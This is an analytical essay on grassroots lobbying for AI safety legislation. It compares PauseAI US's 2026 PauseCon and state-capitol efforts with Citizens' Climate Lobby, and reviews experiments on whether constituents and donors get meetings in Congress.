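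The vote is slightly better evidence for CCL. About 9% of the caucus's Republicans opposed the resolution, compared with about 1% of other House Republicans. Membership may have swayed one or two of them, but more likely the caucus attracted members who already cared. All four dissenters had joined early, before membership became an easy credential. Two were from the southern tip of Florida, where rising seas are a local problem, so they had reason to care regardless of CCL's lobbying. Three of the four had left the House by the following January, and CCL lost relationships that had taken years to build.

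The lesson for AI safety volunteers is to be careful about what they count as support. Joining a caucus or signing a statement commits a member of Congress to very little, and CCL learned how little only when its opponents forced a vote.

### The climate law that left out the fee

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. It relied on subsidies such as tax credits for clean energy and did not include a carbon fee.

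CCL had come closer to winning a carbon fee than this suggests. *This major climate bill is signed, sealed, delivered* (Valk, 2022), CCL's history of the campaign, reports that volunteers and their contacts sent senators 54,000 calls and emails in the summer of 2021. A Senate staffer told one volunteer that carbon pricing had come up in a meeting because her office, which had been getting no calls about it, was suddenly getting a lot. By September the Senate Finance Committee was considering a carbon fee with rebates, which had not been in the Democrats' earlier outline. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said that 49 of the 50 Democrats needed would vote for one. The fiftieth, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, said a carbon tax was "not on the board at all".

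This episode is probably CCL's best evidence of influence, because the staffer directly tied her office's attention to the calls. But it concerns calls and emails more than meetings, and it shows that a campaign can persuade nearly everyone it needs and still lose. CCL had given Manchin special attention, with newspaper articles, video messages and a version of "Hey Jude" addressed to him.

Valk nonetheless claims a large share of the credit for the law. CCL's volunteers held 920 meetings with congressional offices in the year before it passed. Senators gave up on an earlier climate bill when it stalled in 2010, and he thinks they persisted in 2022 because constituents had made the issue matter to them. He writes that Manchin turned out to have been listening.

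Manchin's own account points to other reasons for his change of mind. His stated objection was inflation. In the final weeks he was reassured about it by the economist Larry Summers and a University of Pennsylvania budget model, while a fellow senator appealed to his pride. A senator was also urging executives at large companies to press for a deal. Constituents may have kept other Democrats in the negotiations, which would be a real contribution, but the history gives no way to separate CCL's part from that of the rest of the climate movement or from the party's own wish for a major law.

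CCL makes a weaker claim of the same kind about July 2025. It had asked offices to resist further limits on clean energy tax credits, and about a week later several Republican senators were pressing the administration on that issue. CCL pointed out that its volunteers had met with all of those senators' offices. But CCL visits nearly every Senate office, so it would probably have met with theirs whether or not its lobbying influenced them.

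Weeks before that lobby day, Congress had rolled back clean energy measures in the 2022 law that CCL was trying to protect. Valk had also hoped that the law's fee on methane would show the value of making polluters pay, but in 2025 Congress postponed it until 2034, before the government had collected anything. After 2022, CCL had begun lobbying on several subjects besides carbon pricing. In 2026 it asked for faster permits for energy projects and protection from wildfires. CCL says it contributed to four climate bills that became law between 2022 and 2025, so its more modest requests may have been more effective.

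### Outside evaluations

Giving What We Can, which advises people on effective donations, assessed CCL shortly before 2017 and called it one of the most promising climate advocacy organisations it had looked at. It compared organisations, drawing partly on what CCL told it about budgets and plans. This comparison provides little evidence of how meetings affect legislators, though it may be a sensible way to choose a charity. The assessment also came before CCL had a bill in Congress.

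Stein and Huynh, of the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, modelled the cost-effectiveness of American climate activism in general. Their model estimates how activism affects emissions by changing a bill's chance of passing, with separate cases for a bipartisan bill and one passed on party lines. The result depends heavily on how much they assume activism raises that chance, and CCL's history doesn't provide that number. It would also be hard to estimate from CCL's lobby days now, because in 2023 its volunteers visited all but six Senate offices, which left few for comparison.

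### Where AI volunteers stand by comparison

AI groups already do much of what CCL does, whether or not they learned it from CCL. PauseAI US trains local leaders to set up constituent meetings in their districts, and the Pittsburgh coalition built up contact with a single office over several months. CCL's other habits, such as assigning a notetaker and opening with thanks, would take little effort to copy.

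CCL's stable ask is harder for AI safety volunteers to copy. CCL kept carbon fee and dividend as its central policy for more than a decade, and support for it grew to include over 3,000 statements from community leaders and 168 endorsements and resolutions from local and tribal governments. The volunteers at PauseCon had a treaty and a stalled bill to offer. They can hardly ask a city council to endorse a treaty, and many don't want to spend years on the bill.

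AI volunteers also have far fewer chapters. PauseAI US is active in 20 cities, according to *Local Group Leader*, an advertisement for volunteer organisers. CCL also started small, with only seven groups at the end of 2008, which makes the number less discouraging. But 20 cities can't supply constituents for all 435 House districts. Until there are more chapters, most members of Congress will hear about AI only from professionals, if at all.

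The public had also been hearing about climate change for decades by the time CCL's bill appeared. In a poll that Winchester cites, 71% of registered voters wanted fossil fuel companies to pay a carbon tax. PauseAI US says most Americans don't know that a pause in AI development is possible. But public familiarity with climate change did not get CCL's bill passed, and it came with entrenched party positions and well-funded opponents. AI has been less partisan so far. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has backers in both parties, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, has written to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause development of their most advanced models, as *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* notes. Volunteers who reach Republican offices before the party settles its view might do better than CCL did.

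Of the conditions CCL had, time is the one AI safety volunteers are least likely to share. CCL took almost ten years to get from choosing a policy to having a bill introduced, and another three to reach its peak of 95 cosponsors. At that pace, a campaign that chose its policy in 2026 would reach peak support around 2039 and still not have passed a law. Many AI volunteers expect superintelligence well before then.

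## Lobby days on AI in Congress and US state capitals

PauseCon, which brought volunteers to Congress in April 2026, is the closest thing AI safety has to a CCL lobby day. By then, professionals had been talking to congressional offices about extinction risk for about three years. In state capitals, unpaid people have mostly done other things, such as signing letters. The table lists the main efforts for which someone has given a figure. It includes an industry lobby day, a letter and a conference, which are easy to confuse with volunteer lobbying in accounts of the pressure on legislators.

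| Date | Event | Who took part | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Briefings in Congress for the Center for AI Safety | One professional | 50–70 meetings | The professional |
| From August 2024 | Briefings in Congress for PauseAI US | One professional | 16 offices | The professional |
| 2025 | Tech:NYC lobby day, Albany | 24 companies | 34 meetings | The organiser |
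| December 2025 | Letter to New York's governor | Parents | More than 150 people | A news report |
| April 2026 | PauseCon, Washington | Mostly volunteers | At least 60 people with meetings | An attendee |
| September 2026 | Pro-Human Assembly, Washington | Campaigners, politicians and others | Several hundred people | A news report |

Only the figures for the letter and the assembly come from journalists, and neither of those is a count of office meetings.

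### Professionals went first

Akash's 2023 meetings for the Center for AI Safety and Felix De Simone's meetings for PauseAI US were paid briefings. De Simone began working in Washington in August 2024 and wrote about his first 16 congressional offices a few months later. He deliberately met with both parties and focused on members of the House science committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and a bipartisan House task force, all of which deal with AI. He said he was the first to tell many offices that people might lose control of AI.

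He had previously worked on environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, where he met with about 60 state offices. Both legislatures passed the bills he was working on, one on clean energy and the other on protecting pollinators, despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. This experience makes him a good person to send to Congress, but it also makes his reception there a poor guide to how an office would treat a nervous first-time visitor.

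De Simone planned to speak with more than 50 additional offices over the following six months and to invite dozens of staffers at a time to briefings on extinction risk, a pause and international coordination. If he kept to that plan, his visits make up about a third of the 194 meetings PauseAI US now counts.

Some volunteers were already lobbying from home. At PauseCon, a local organiser described pestering his representative's office for weeks until it "got on board". It is unclear what the office agreed to do, since the phrase could mean anything from sending a friendly email to cosponsoring a bill.

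In an appeal for money to buy better software, PauseAI US says that 500 calls from its supporters helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. That is less than one call for each of Congress's 535 voting members, and so few calls seem unlikely to have made much difference on their own. The true number may be higher, because callers had to report their calls on a separate form and many probably didn't. Either way, the number of calls doesn't show whether they influenced Congress, which is much harder to find out.

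### PauseCon

PauseAI US advertised PauseCon as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. It ran from Saturday 11 April to Tuesday 14 April 2026, and people had to apply to attend. After training, volunteers visited Congress on the Monday and Tuesday, and each was due to meet with all three of their congressional offices.

That proved too ambitious. De Simone scheduled meetings for at least sixty people, according to one attendee, but he couldn't get one with every relevant office. Volunteers dropped in on the others without an appointment, left printed material and asked for the contact details of someone they could write to.

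Sixty volunteers took part in PauseCon's lobbying, but nobody has published the number of meetings they held. If each had visited three offices alone, there would have been 180 meetings. The real number must be lower, since people from the same state share two senators and often went together. At CCL's ratio of about one meeting for every two volunteers, PauseCon would have held around thirty. It may have held more, since its volunteers were probably spread more thinly across the country than CCL's.

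The same attendee reported that on Monday, after the meeting at Robert Menendez's office, he and other New Jersey volunteers dropped in at Senator Cory Booker's office. Nobody was free to see them, but they left with contact details.

On Tuesday several of them made their pitch to a staffer for New Jersey's other senator, Andy Kim. The attendee then hurried across Capitol Hill alone to meet a staffer for his own congressman, Donald Norcross. The staffer had asked to meet earlier than planned and brought a colleague, which the attendee hoped was a sign of interest. Finally, he and De Simone went to Veronica Escobar's office expecting to meet the congresswoman, but she was reportedly stuck in a vote and could only drop in to say hello.

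In two days, he had four scheduled meetings and one drop-in, and saw a legislator for a few moments. Congress had just returned from recess, and schedules are apparently often chaotic then. A later week might have been better for meeting members in person, although votes can interrupt a meeting in any week.

This attendee was an unusual volunteer. He works for MIRI and had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, though he came to PauseCon in a personal capacity. When a staffer asked how soon he expected dangerous AI, he brought up *AI 2027*, a widely read set of forecasts. Another staffer asked how PauseAI US engages with AI companies. The group's official answer is that it doesn't, so he took over and drew on conversations among people who work on AI safety, which few constituents would have heard.

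He also showed De Simone a graphic of statements about AI risk by politicians from both parties, and they printed a copy for Escobar's office. De Simone wished he had known about it when he was making the volunteers' binders. A graphic like this should be useful to any volunteer, because a cautious staffer will want to know which of the member's colleagues have already spoken about AI risk.

The attendee's description of a less experienced volunteer is brief but more representative. A young man spoke with a trembling voice and shaking hands, then came out of his representative's office gushing and proud. His pride is a good sign that he will ask for another meeting, but it isn't evidence of what the staffer thought of the first one.

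Volunteers also rallied outside the Capitol on Monday from four until six. PauseAI's event page listed 53 people as planning to come. The attendee noticed little interest from outsiders, though some passers-by stopped to talk, and thought the rally mainly helped volunteers feel part of a group.

The most concrete result the attendee reports is that some New Jersey volunteers had a good meeting with their representative's office, which gave them a possible way into at least two others. That is more encouraging than a friendly reception alone. But he wrote soon after the conference and was very enthusiastic about it, and a lead like this can easily come to nothing.

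PauseAI US could make its next lobby day much easier to judge by publishing a list of the offices visited that shows, for each one, whether a constituent was present, what the volunteers asked for and what the member had done three months later. It could leave out anything a staffer said in confidence. CCL's volunteers already send in notes on every meeting, so this is evidently manageable.

PauseAI US has grown since the conference. In April it had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year. By October it said it had founded more than 50, in 25 states. Its advertisement for local leaders mentions only 20 cities, which may mean the advertisement is older or some groups have lapsed. If all 25 states have active volunteers, PauseAI US can send a constituent to meet each of half the senators.

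### The bill volunteers took with them

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the volunteers' fallback request, on 29 September 2025. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power would have to take part and submit their models for government testing before release. The rules would also cover open-source releases, and developers who broke them could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The largest AI companies could afford the minimum fine for a long time, but the government could seek larger fines.

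A developer complies with the bill by joining the programme and giving the department what it asks for. The bill sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Each year, the department would send Congress a detailed recommendation on how the federal government should oversee advanced AI. Some people at PauseCon understandably called it a messaging bill. Mandatory testing would be a real change, but Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could stop a dangerous model because of its test results.

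In March 2026, three weeks before PauseCon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn became the bill's second cosponsor, after Blumenthal. She sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill had stalled, and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

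By June the bill was still in committee and no one else had cosponsored it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed Blackburn as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, and 14 other Republicans on the committee had yet to join her. So about two months after PauseCon, the volunteers' request that was easiest to check had produced no visible result. The offices they visited included that of Andy Kim, who sits on the committee.

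This is only mild evidence against the lobby day. The bill was the fallback, so some offices may barely have heard about it, and House members can't cosponsor a Senate bill. New senators may also take longer than two months to decide. But if the campaign had won over even a few senators, at least one would probably have signed on.

It also matters which volunteers visited which offices, since Republicans control the committee. PauseCon drew people from Texas and Alaska, the home states of the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and another member, Dan Sullivan. On this particular request, one persistent Texan would probably help more than a dozen people from New Jersey, and PauseAI US would do well to recruit first in the states of the committee's 14 Republicans.

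The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would have to collect cosponsors again.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised the next big gathering in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times report cited in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a conference on AI legislation. It doesn't seem to have been a lobby day, because news coverage concentrates on the speeches and doesn't mention organised visits to congressional offices, though some attendees may have arranged their own.

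Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Senator Bernie Sanders, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Blackburn among the speakers, along with union leaders, actors, an archbishop and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. Some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the November elections, a different way of pressuring politicians from meeting their staff.

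Sanders used his speech to urge President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. PauseCon's volunteers had asked for nearly the same thing in April. The day after the speech, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. The volunteers can't be credited with much of this, because AI-driven security breaches were in the news and some of the industry's most powerful leaders had endorsed slowing down the weekend before the assembly.

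Sanders also arranged a private, hour-long bipartisan briefing for senators for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Volunteers could not offer that much expertise, but a senator convinced by such a briefing might still wonder whether anybody at home cares, and a few constituents could answer that.

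Bannon said in his speech that Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down, so the president would have to act instead. The events of that month support his first point. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early* (McDaniel, 2026) reported on 18 September that the House had left until after the midterm elections. At the end of the month, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on, so a volunteer who persuaded her representative that autumn would have had little effect on the law.

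Volunteers can't easily get a meeting at the White House, but they can get one with their representative's staff, and members of Congress can still press a president of their own party in public or in private. The early departure also put representatives back in their districts during an election campaign, when they have good reason to be polite to voters. Late September and October were probably a good time for people who couldn't travel to Washington to ask for a meeting.

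By then volunteers also had a bill that matched their main request much better. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled legislation to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised them for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". A staffer who met both a PauseAI volunteer and a professional from the Alliance could therefore conclude that people who worry about AI disagree about what to do. Volunteers should be ready to explain why they prefer their own approach.

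### How a state capital changes the meeting

State legislators are usually easier to reach than members of Congress, partly because they have fewer constituents. The average US House district has about 760,000 people, while a New York State Assembly district has about 135,000, so ten visitors to an Assembly member's office make up as large a share of the district as 56 at a House office. New Hampshire has 400 state representatives, one for roughly every 3,400 people, and a volunteer there may already know her representative.

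California is an exception. Each of its 40 state senators represents nearly a million people, more than a member of the US House does. Members of the State Assembly represent about half as many. Volunteers who go to Sacramento will find full-time legislators with professional aides, and committee staff who write an analysis of each bill.

Volunteers are much more likely to meet the legislator in states where legislators have few staff. New Hampshire pays its representatives $100 a year and gives them no personal staff. A representative there can agree to a request on the spot, but may have a full-time job elsewhere and nobody to read a two-page summary or check its accuracy. Volunteers should therefore keep the explanation short and bring the name of an expert who will answer questions. They will also have to keep in touch with the legislator directly, because there is no technology staffer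 to send news to.

Volunteers also have to change their request when they lobby in state capitals such as Albany or Sacramento. PauseCon's main request is for a treaty, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. A state legislator could support a resolution calling for one, but she would use more of her power by supporting a bill that regulates AI developers.

State bills can also move quickly. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, on the safety of the most powerful AI models, in the last days of their 2025 session along with hundreds of other bills, as WRVO (2025) reported. A volunteer who visited that week would have had to compete with all those bills for legislators' attention. Visiting early in the session is better, because legislators have time to listen and can still ask for changes.

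### Sacramento

The public record of the campaigns over California's two main AI safety bills is mostly about organisations with paid staff rather than volunteers. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety and security protocols, and would have given whistleblowers some protection. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

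Encode worked on both bills, and its volunteers can be hard to distinguish from its professionals. High-school students started it as a youth organisation in 2020, but it now has paid policy staff, including a vice president of public policy. It describes its work as advocating for laws, building coalitions and influencing leaders. A count of Encode's meetings would need to separate those held by employees from those held by students visiting their own assembly members.

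California volunteers may well have visited Sacramento for these bills, but nobody seems to have published numbers even as specific as PauseCon's, which were themselves vague. A volunteer could have won over both her assembly member and her state senator on SB 1047 and still have lost, because the governor, who answers to the whole state, vetoed the bill. Campaigners need a plan for the governor's decision before the legislature votes.

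### Albany

Supporters of New York's RAISE Act faced the same problem after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Manhattan assembly member, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which was meant to prevent disasters such as an AI model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* explains that the state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

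On 12 December, parents, including some who had lost children after harm from chatbots or social media, wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul. In the letter, posted by Tech Oversight Project (2025), they accused some of the largest AI companies of an aggressive lobbying campaign against even basic safety requirements. More than 150 parents wanted her to sign the bill without changes, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Tech Oversight Project's *Press Releases* (2025). In a Buffalo News opinion piece, supporters asked why students face rules and AI companies don't.

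The RAISE Act became law, as Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026) reported. But Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, so the law was weaker than the bill the parents had asked her to sign. Without public pressure, she might have vetoed it or weakened it further, but a letter sent in the last weeks of a six-month negotiation can't show that.

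The parents' letter wasn't a lobby day either, since they were writing to a governor and didn't need to meet anyone. If volunteers also held organised meetings with legislators about the RAISE Act, those meetings are much less well documented than the letter.

Parents were more visible in person at AI Week in the New York State Capitol in 2026. According to the New York State Senate, three legislators hosted four days of events with sponsors of AI bills and advocates from groups such as Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, also took part. She lives in California and isn't a constituent of any New York legislator, so her presence probably mattered because of what had happened to her family. We can learn little from her visit about how legislators would respond to an ordinary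 constituent, particularly one worried about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

The lobby days in Albany with the best-documented attendance and meetings are those of the technology industry rather than its critics. Tech:NYC, an industry group, brought 24 technology companies to the capital in 2025 for 34 meetings with legislators and their staff. At another of its lobby days, more than 25 leaders from 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, held nearly 30 meetings. These are Tech:NYC's own figures, but they give some idea of how often legislators and their staff meet with the industry.

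Bores later ran for Congress and lost a closely watched primary in June 2026 in which AI safety was a central issue. Other state legislators may have taken that as a warning. One primary is too little evidence that voters punish politicians for taking up AI safety, but volunteers who ask a legislator to lead on AI should be ready to explain who will support her if she does.

Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest AI companies' safety practices. Encode says it helped pass the law and stood beside Governor JB Pritzker as he signed it. Three large states now have laws on frontier AI, and in each the easiest lobbying to document is professional. Volunteers may have contributed too, but their work is harder to trace. Professional groups list their wins on their websites and want to impress donors, while constituents who meet with their assembly members usually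 don't publicize it.

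## Whether ordinary constituents get the meeting

Citizens' Climate Lobby meets with nearly every Senate office, but it has had almost twenty years to build those contacts. Most AI safety volunteers are writing to offices that have never heard of them. In one large experiment, a little under half of House offices agreed to meet a group of constituents after one or two emails, though they almost never offered a meeting with the member of Congress.

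### The donor experiment

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members. In the summer of 2013, CREDO wanted more cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 representatives who had not yet cosponsored the bill, all from one party (presumably the Democrats). In each district, it first found around a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns and would come to a meeting.

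The researchers put the offices into groups of three, matched on ideology, seniority and environmental voting record, among other things. The email to one randomly chosen office in each group described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other two described them only as "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same. An organiser sent them to the scheduler, who manages the member's diary, and asked for half an hour with the member or, failing that, an aide, in the district office or by phone. If nobody replied within three working days, the organiser sent only one reminder.

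The table shows the most senior person each office offered.

| Person offered | "Local constituents" (127 offices) | "Local campaign donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
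| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Only 2.4% of offices offered constituents a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, who runs the office, while 12.5% offered one to donors. If we also count deputy chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who manage the policy staff, the figures are 5.5% and 18.8%, so donors got a meeting with a senior official between three and four times as often.

These percentages come from very few offices, three against eight in the first comparison and seven against twelve in the second. If the label had made no difference, gaps this large would have appeared less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real, though its size is much less certain.

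The bottom row matters more to most volunteers. Some 43.3% of offices gave constituents any meeting and 48.4% gave donors one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The article's text mistakenly gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares that granted a meeting, but those are the shares that didn't. TIME's *Money Really Does Open Doors In Washington* confirms this by reporting that 86 offices accepted.) So being a donor got people meetings with more senior people, but did little or nothing to improve their chances of getting a meeting at all.

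A 43% success rate is encouraging for so little effort. Kalla and Broockman think phone calls or a visit would have won more meetings, but they ruled these out so that CREDO would treat all the offices alike. PauseAI's promise that anyone persistent enough will get a meeting may well be true, but this experiment didn't test it because CREDO wasn't persistent.

On the other hand, these constituents differed somewhat from ordinary ones, because an established group wrote on behalf of a dozen of them and told each office that they would explain what the member's "base" wanted. A lobby day works in much the same way, but a lone volunteer writing to a representative she would never vote for may do worse. She is also unlikely to meet a member or chief of staff. At the constituents' rate, she would have to ask about 42 offices to expect one such meeting, and she has only three.

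The experiment covers one party, one liberal group and one bill, and Republican offices might respond differently to constituents and donors. It also can't show why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman (2015), in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, add that some offices may have read the word "donors" as an implicit threat.

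The experiment also doesn't show that access leads to influence. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study. The share was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had offices that never answered the emails. With so few new cosponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Constituents against political action committees

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this one. *A Foot in the Door* (Chin, Bond and Geva, 2000) reports an experiment in which 69 House staffers made simulated scheduling decisions in Washington in the autumn of 1996. The experiment varied whether a request came from a constituent and whether it came from a political action committee (PAC), an organisation that collects donations and gives them to candidates. Constituents had a significant advantage in getting access to the member, but PACs did not.

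The two studies disagree only about the effect of money. Chin and colleagues found that being a constituent helps, which Kalla and Broockman couldn't test because all of CREDO's visitors were local.

The most likely explanation is that one study asked staffers what they would do and the other observed what they did. Staffers in an exercise know that researchers are studying them, and few would want to appear to sell their boss's time. A House chief of staff quoted in Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) wanted visitors never to mention contributions, because it suggests that they and the member "are for sale". A staffer who feels that way will probably give PACs no advantage in an exercise, whether or not PACs get one in practice.

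There are other possible explanations. Unlike a PAC, which is an organisation, CREDO's donors were also voters. Between the two studies, the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let independent groups spend unlimited sums on elections, which may have made offices keener to please donors. The sample of 69 staffers could also have been too small to reveal a modest advantage for PACs.

A larger survey experiment fits the CREDO field experiment fairly well, although it seems at first to support the earlier study. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2022) described imaginary requests to 436 congressional staffers, who were no more likely to grant access to donors or lobbyists than to constituents. But the survey measured how likely staff were to take a meeting at all, and CREDO's donors had no clear advantage on that measure either. The real disagreement is about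 who gets to see the member.

A test on real Senate offices suggests the opposite. In 2010 Josh Brodbeck, a consultant from Denver, asked all 100 offices for a meeting about a health care bill, first as a private citizen and then as a registered lobbyist. *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress* (Brodbeck, Harrigan and Smith, 2013) reports that he got 7 meetings as a citizen and 27 as a lobbyist. The ratio was higher for meetings with staffers who had real influence. Based on the percentages in Lewis's *Calling to See if a U.S. Senator Actually Cares*, he got about two of these as a citizen and about thirteen as a lobbyist.

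More than one thing changed between the two rounds, although Smith told Lewis that only one did. The citizen always went first, so by the second round Brodbeck had already practised on every office. More importantly for volunteers, a man from Denver is a constituent of only two senators. His seven meetings show how offices treat a stranger from another state, but provide almost no evidence of how they treat their own voters.

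In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment with public records requests to American cities and found no evidence that donors did better. That result may not apply to meetings with members of Congress, because a member can give each half hour to only one group, while a city can release the same records to any number of people.

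### Getting past the scheduler

Schedulers put constituents first. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, collected almost 450 responses from staff between 2010 and 2013 for its report *Face-to-Face with Congress*. One House scheduler called the presence of a constituent the "number one factor" in arranging a meeting. According to Roll Call, 64% of staffers preferred that a constituent make the request, only 7% preferred a group's Washington representative, and most of the rest didn't mind.

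This suggests that volunteers should write to their own offices instead of leaving it to an organiser, as many at PauseCon did. But a staffer who prefers to hear from constituents may still say yes to an organiser, and CREDO's organiser did reasonably well. PauseAI US could test this with little effort before its next lobby day by randomly choosing which volunteers send their own requests and which have an employee write for them, then comparing the replies.

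Baillee Brown describes the same priority in Statecraft's *How a Congressional Office Actually Works*. She worked for the San Diego congressman Scott Peters for ten years, first as his scheduler and eventually as his chief of staff. When she received a request, she first considered its connection to the district. When a breast cancer group came to Washington for a lobby day, her office had no time for a visitor from Los Angeles. An AI safety volunteer who asked for a meeting on behalf of a constituent could expect the same answer, unless the constituent came too.

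Brown also considered whether the issue fell within Peters's committees or priorities, and how recently he had met the same people. Some groups wanted to come back every other month, which was too often. AI volunteers who want regular contact should therefore ask to see the member only occasionally and keep in touch with staff in between.

Many requests to meet the member fail because of timing, before anyone considers their merits. House members generally fly in on Mondays for votes at 6:30 p.m., and Brown's office used the few hours before the votes for its own staff and scheduling meetings. PauseCon's volunteers mostly met staffers, and they made half their visits on a Monday. They would have had a better chance of meeting members on a Tuesday or Wednesday, although hearings, party meetings and votes fill much of those days too.

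Volunteers who want to meet the member may do better in the district. Brown estimates that members spend a quarter to a third of their time there, and many hold town hall meetings. A constituent who drops in at the Washington office can sometimes get a handshake and a photograph, but not enough time to explain superintelligence.

### What a meeting with a staffer is worth

*Congressional Meetings 101* (2025), a guide for newcomers from the lobbying firm Thorn Run, calls meeting a staffer instead of the member "normal and productive". Lobbyists have a reason to reassure disappointed visitors, but the way offices work partly supports the claim.

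The most useful staffer to meet is usually the legislative assistant who covers the issue. Legislative assistants can't make commitments for the member, but they help recommend how the member should vote.

For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), political scientists interviewed 18 senior congressional staffers about how offices learn what constituents think. When an aide spots a bill the member might cosponsor, or a vote that isn't an easy decision, the office often prepares a memo. The memo typically starts with the legislative assistant and goes up through the legislative director to the chief of staff, and some offices also discuss the main decisions at a weekly meeting. The aide who meets a volunteer may therefore write the first draft of the advice the member reads.

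The best reason to prefer meeting a staffer is that a member who enjoys a ten-minute chat about AI will probably still ask the legislative assistant what to do about it, and an assistant who has never met the volunteer may have nothing to add. Staffers can also read a two-page summary, ask awkward questions and answer an email the following week.

A meeting may also help constituents raise a subject that few others write about. Most offices summarise their mail in regular reports, usually weekly, and about half list only the top issues, commonly three or five, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong. Four letters about superintelligence would almost never make such a list, but a legislative assistant who has spent half an hour on the subject can still bring it up.

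At each step, a busy person can drop the volunteer's point or reduce it to a line. A memo can also make little difference to many votes. The staffers interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* described most votes as "no-brainers" because the parties disagree so clearly, and constituents' opinions seem to play little part in them. AI safety volunteers are better placed to influence a vote than many campaigners, because neither party has a settled position on bills like the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

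Members can also lobby one another directly for cosponsors and votes, which staffers can't do, and they make many decisions without consulting their staff. A volunteer who has only one chance to persuade an office to lead on AI is better off meeting the member, but a legislative assistant is usually enough if she wants the office to study a bill and consider cosponsoring it.

District staff are a weaker substitute. Of the 55 offices that met CREDO's constituents, 16 sent junior district staff. Only about 31% of all the offices approached offered constituents a district director, a legislative assistant or anyone more senior. Some district staff pass concerns on to Washington. One chief of staff described a field representative who heard a pharmaceutical company's worries about a regulation and made sure the right policy aide knew. But a company's specific complaint is easier to pass on than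 a parent's fear of human extinction.

A volunteer should get to know more than one person in the office. If the only aide who understands her concern takes another job, she may have to start again with someone who has never heard of it. House offices had enough trouble keeping staff that they received about 20% more money in 2022, specifically to raise salaries.

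## What legislators and staff learn from constituents who visit

A volunteer who gets a half-hour meeting still has to change what the office believes about its voters and how much attention it gives AI. Staffers say they take visits seriously. They are also bad at judging what their constituents think, so a visitor can inform them or mislead them further.

### Why effort counts

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is convincing because people who didn't mean it wouldn't bother. Suppose 1,000 people in a district are mildly worried about AI and ten are terrified. If a campaign gives them all a form email that takes a minute to send, hundreds of the mildly worried may send it, and a staffer can't tell which messages came from the ten who are terrified. If the campaign asks them to give up a day's work for a meeting, probably only some of the ten will come. The staffer can then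 be fairly sure that her visitors care a great deal and may base their votes on the issue.

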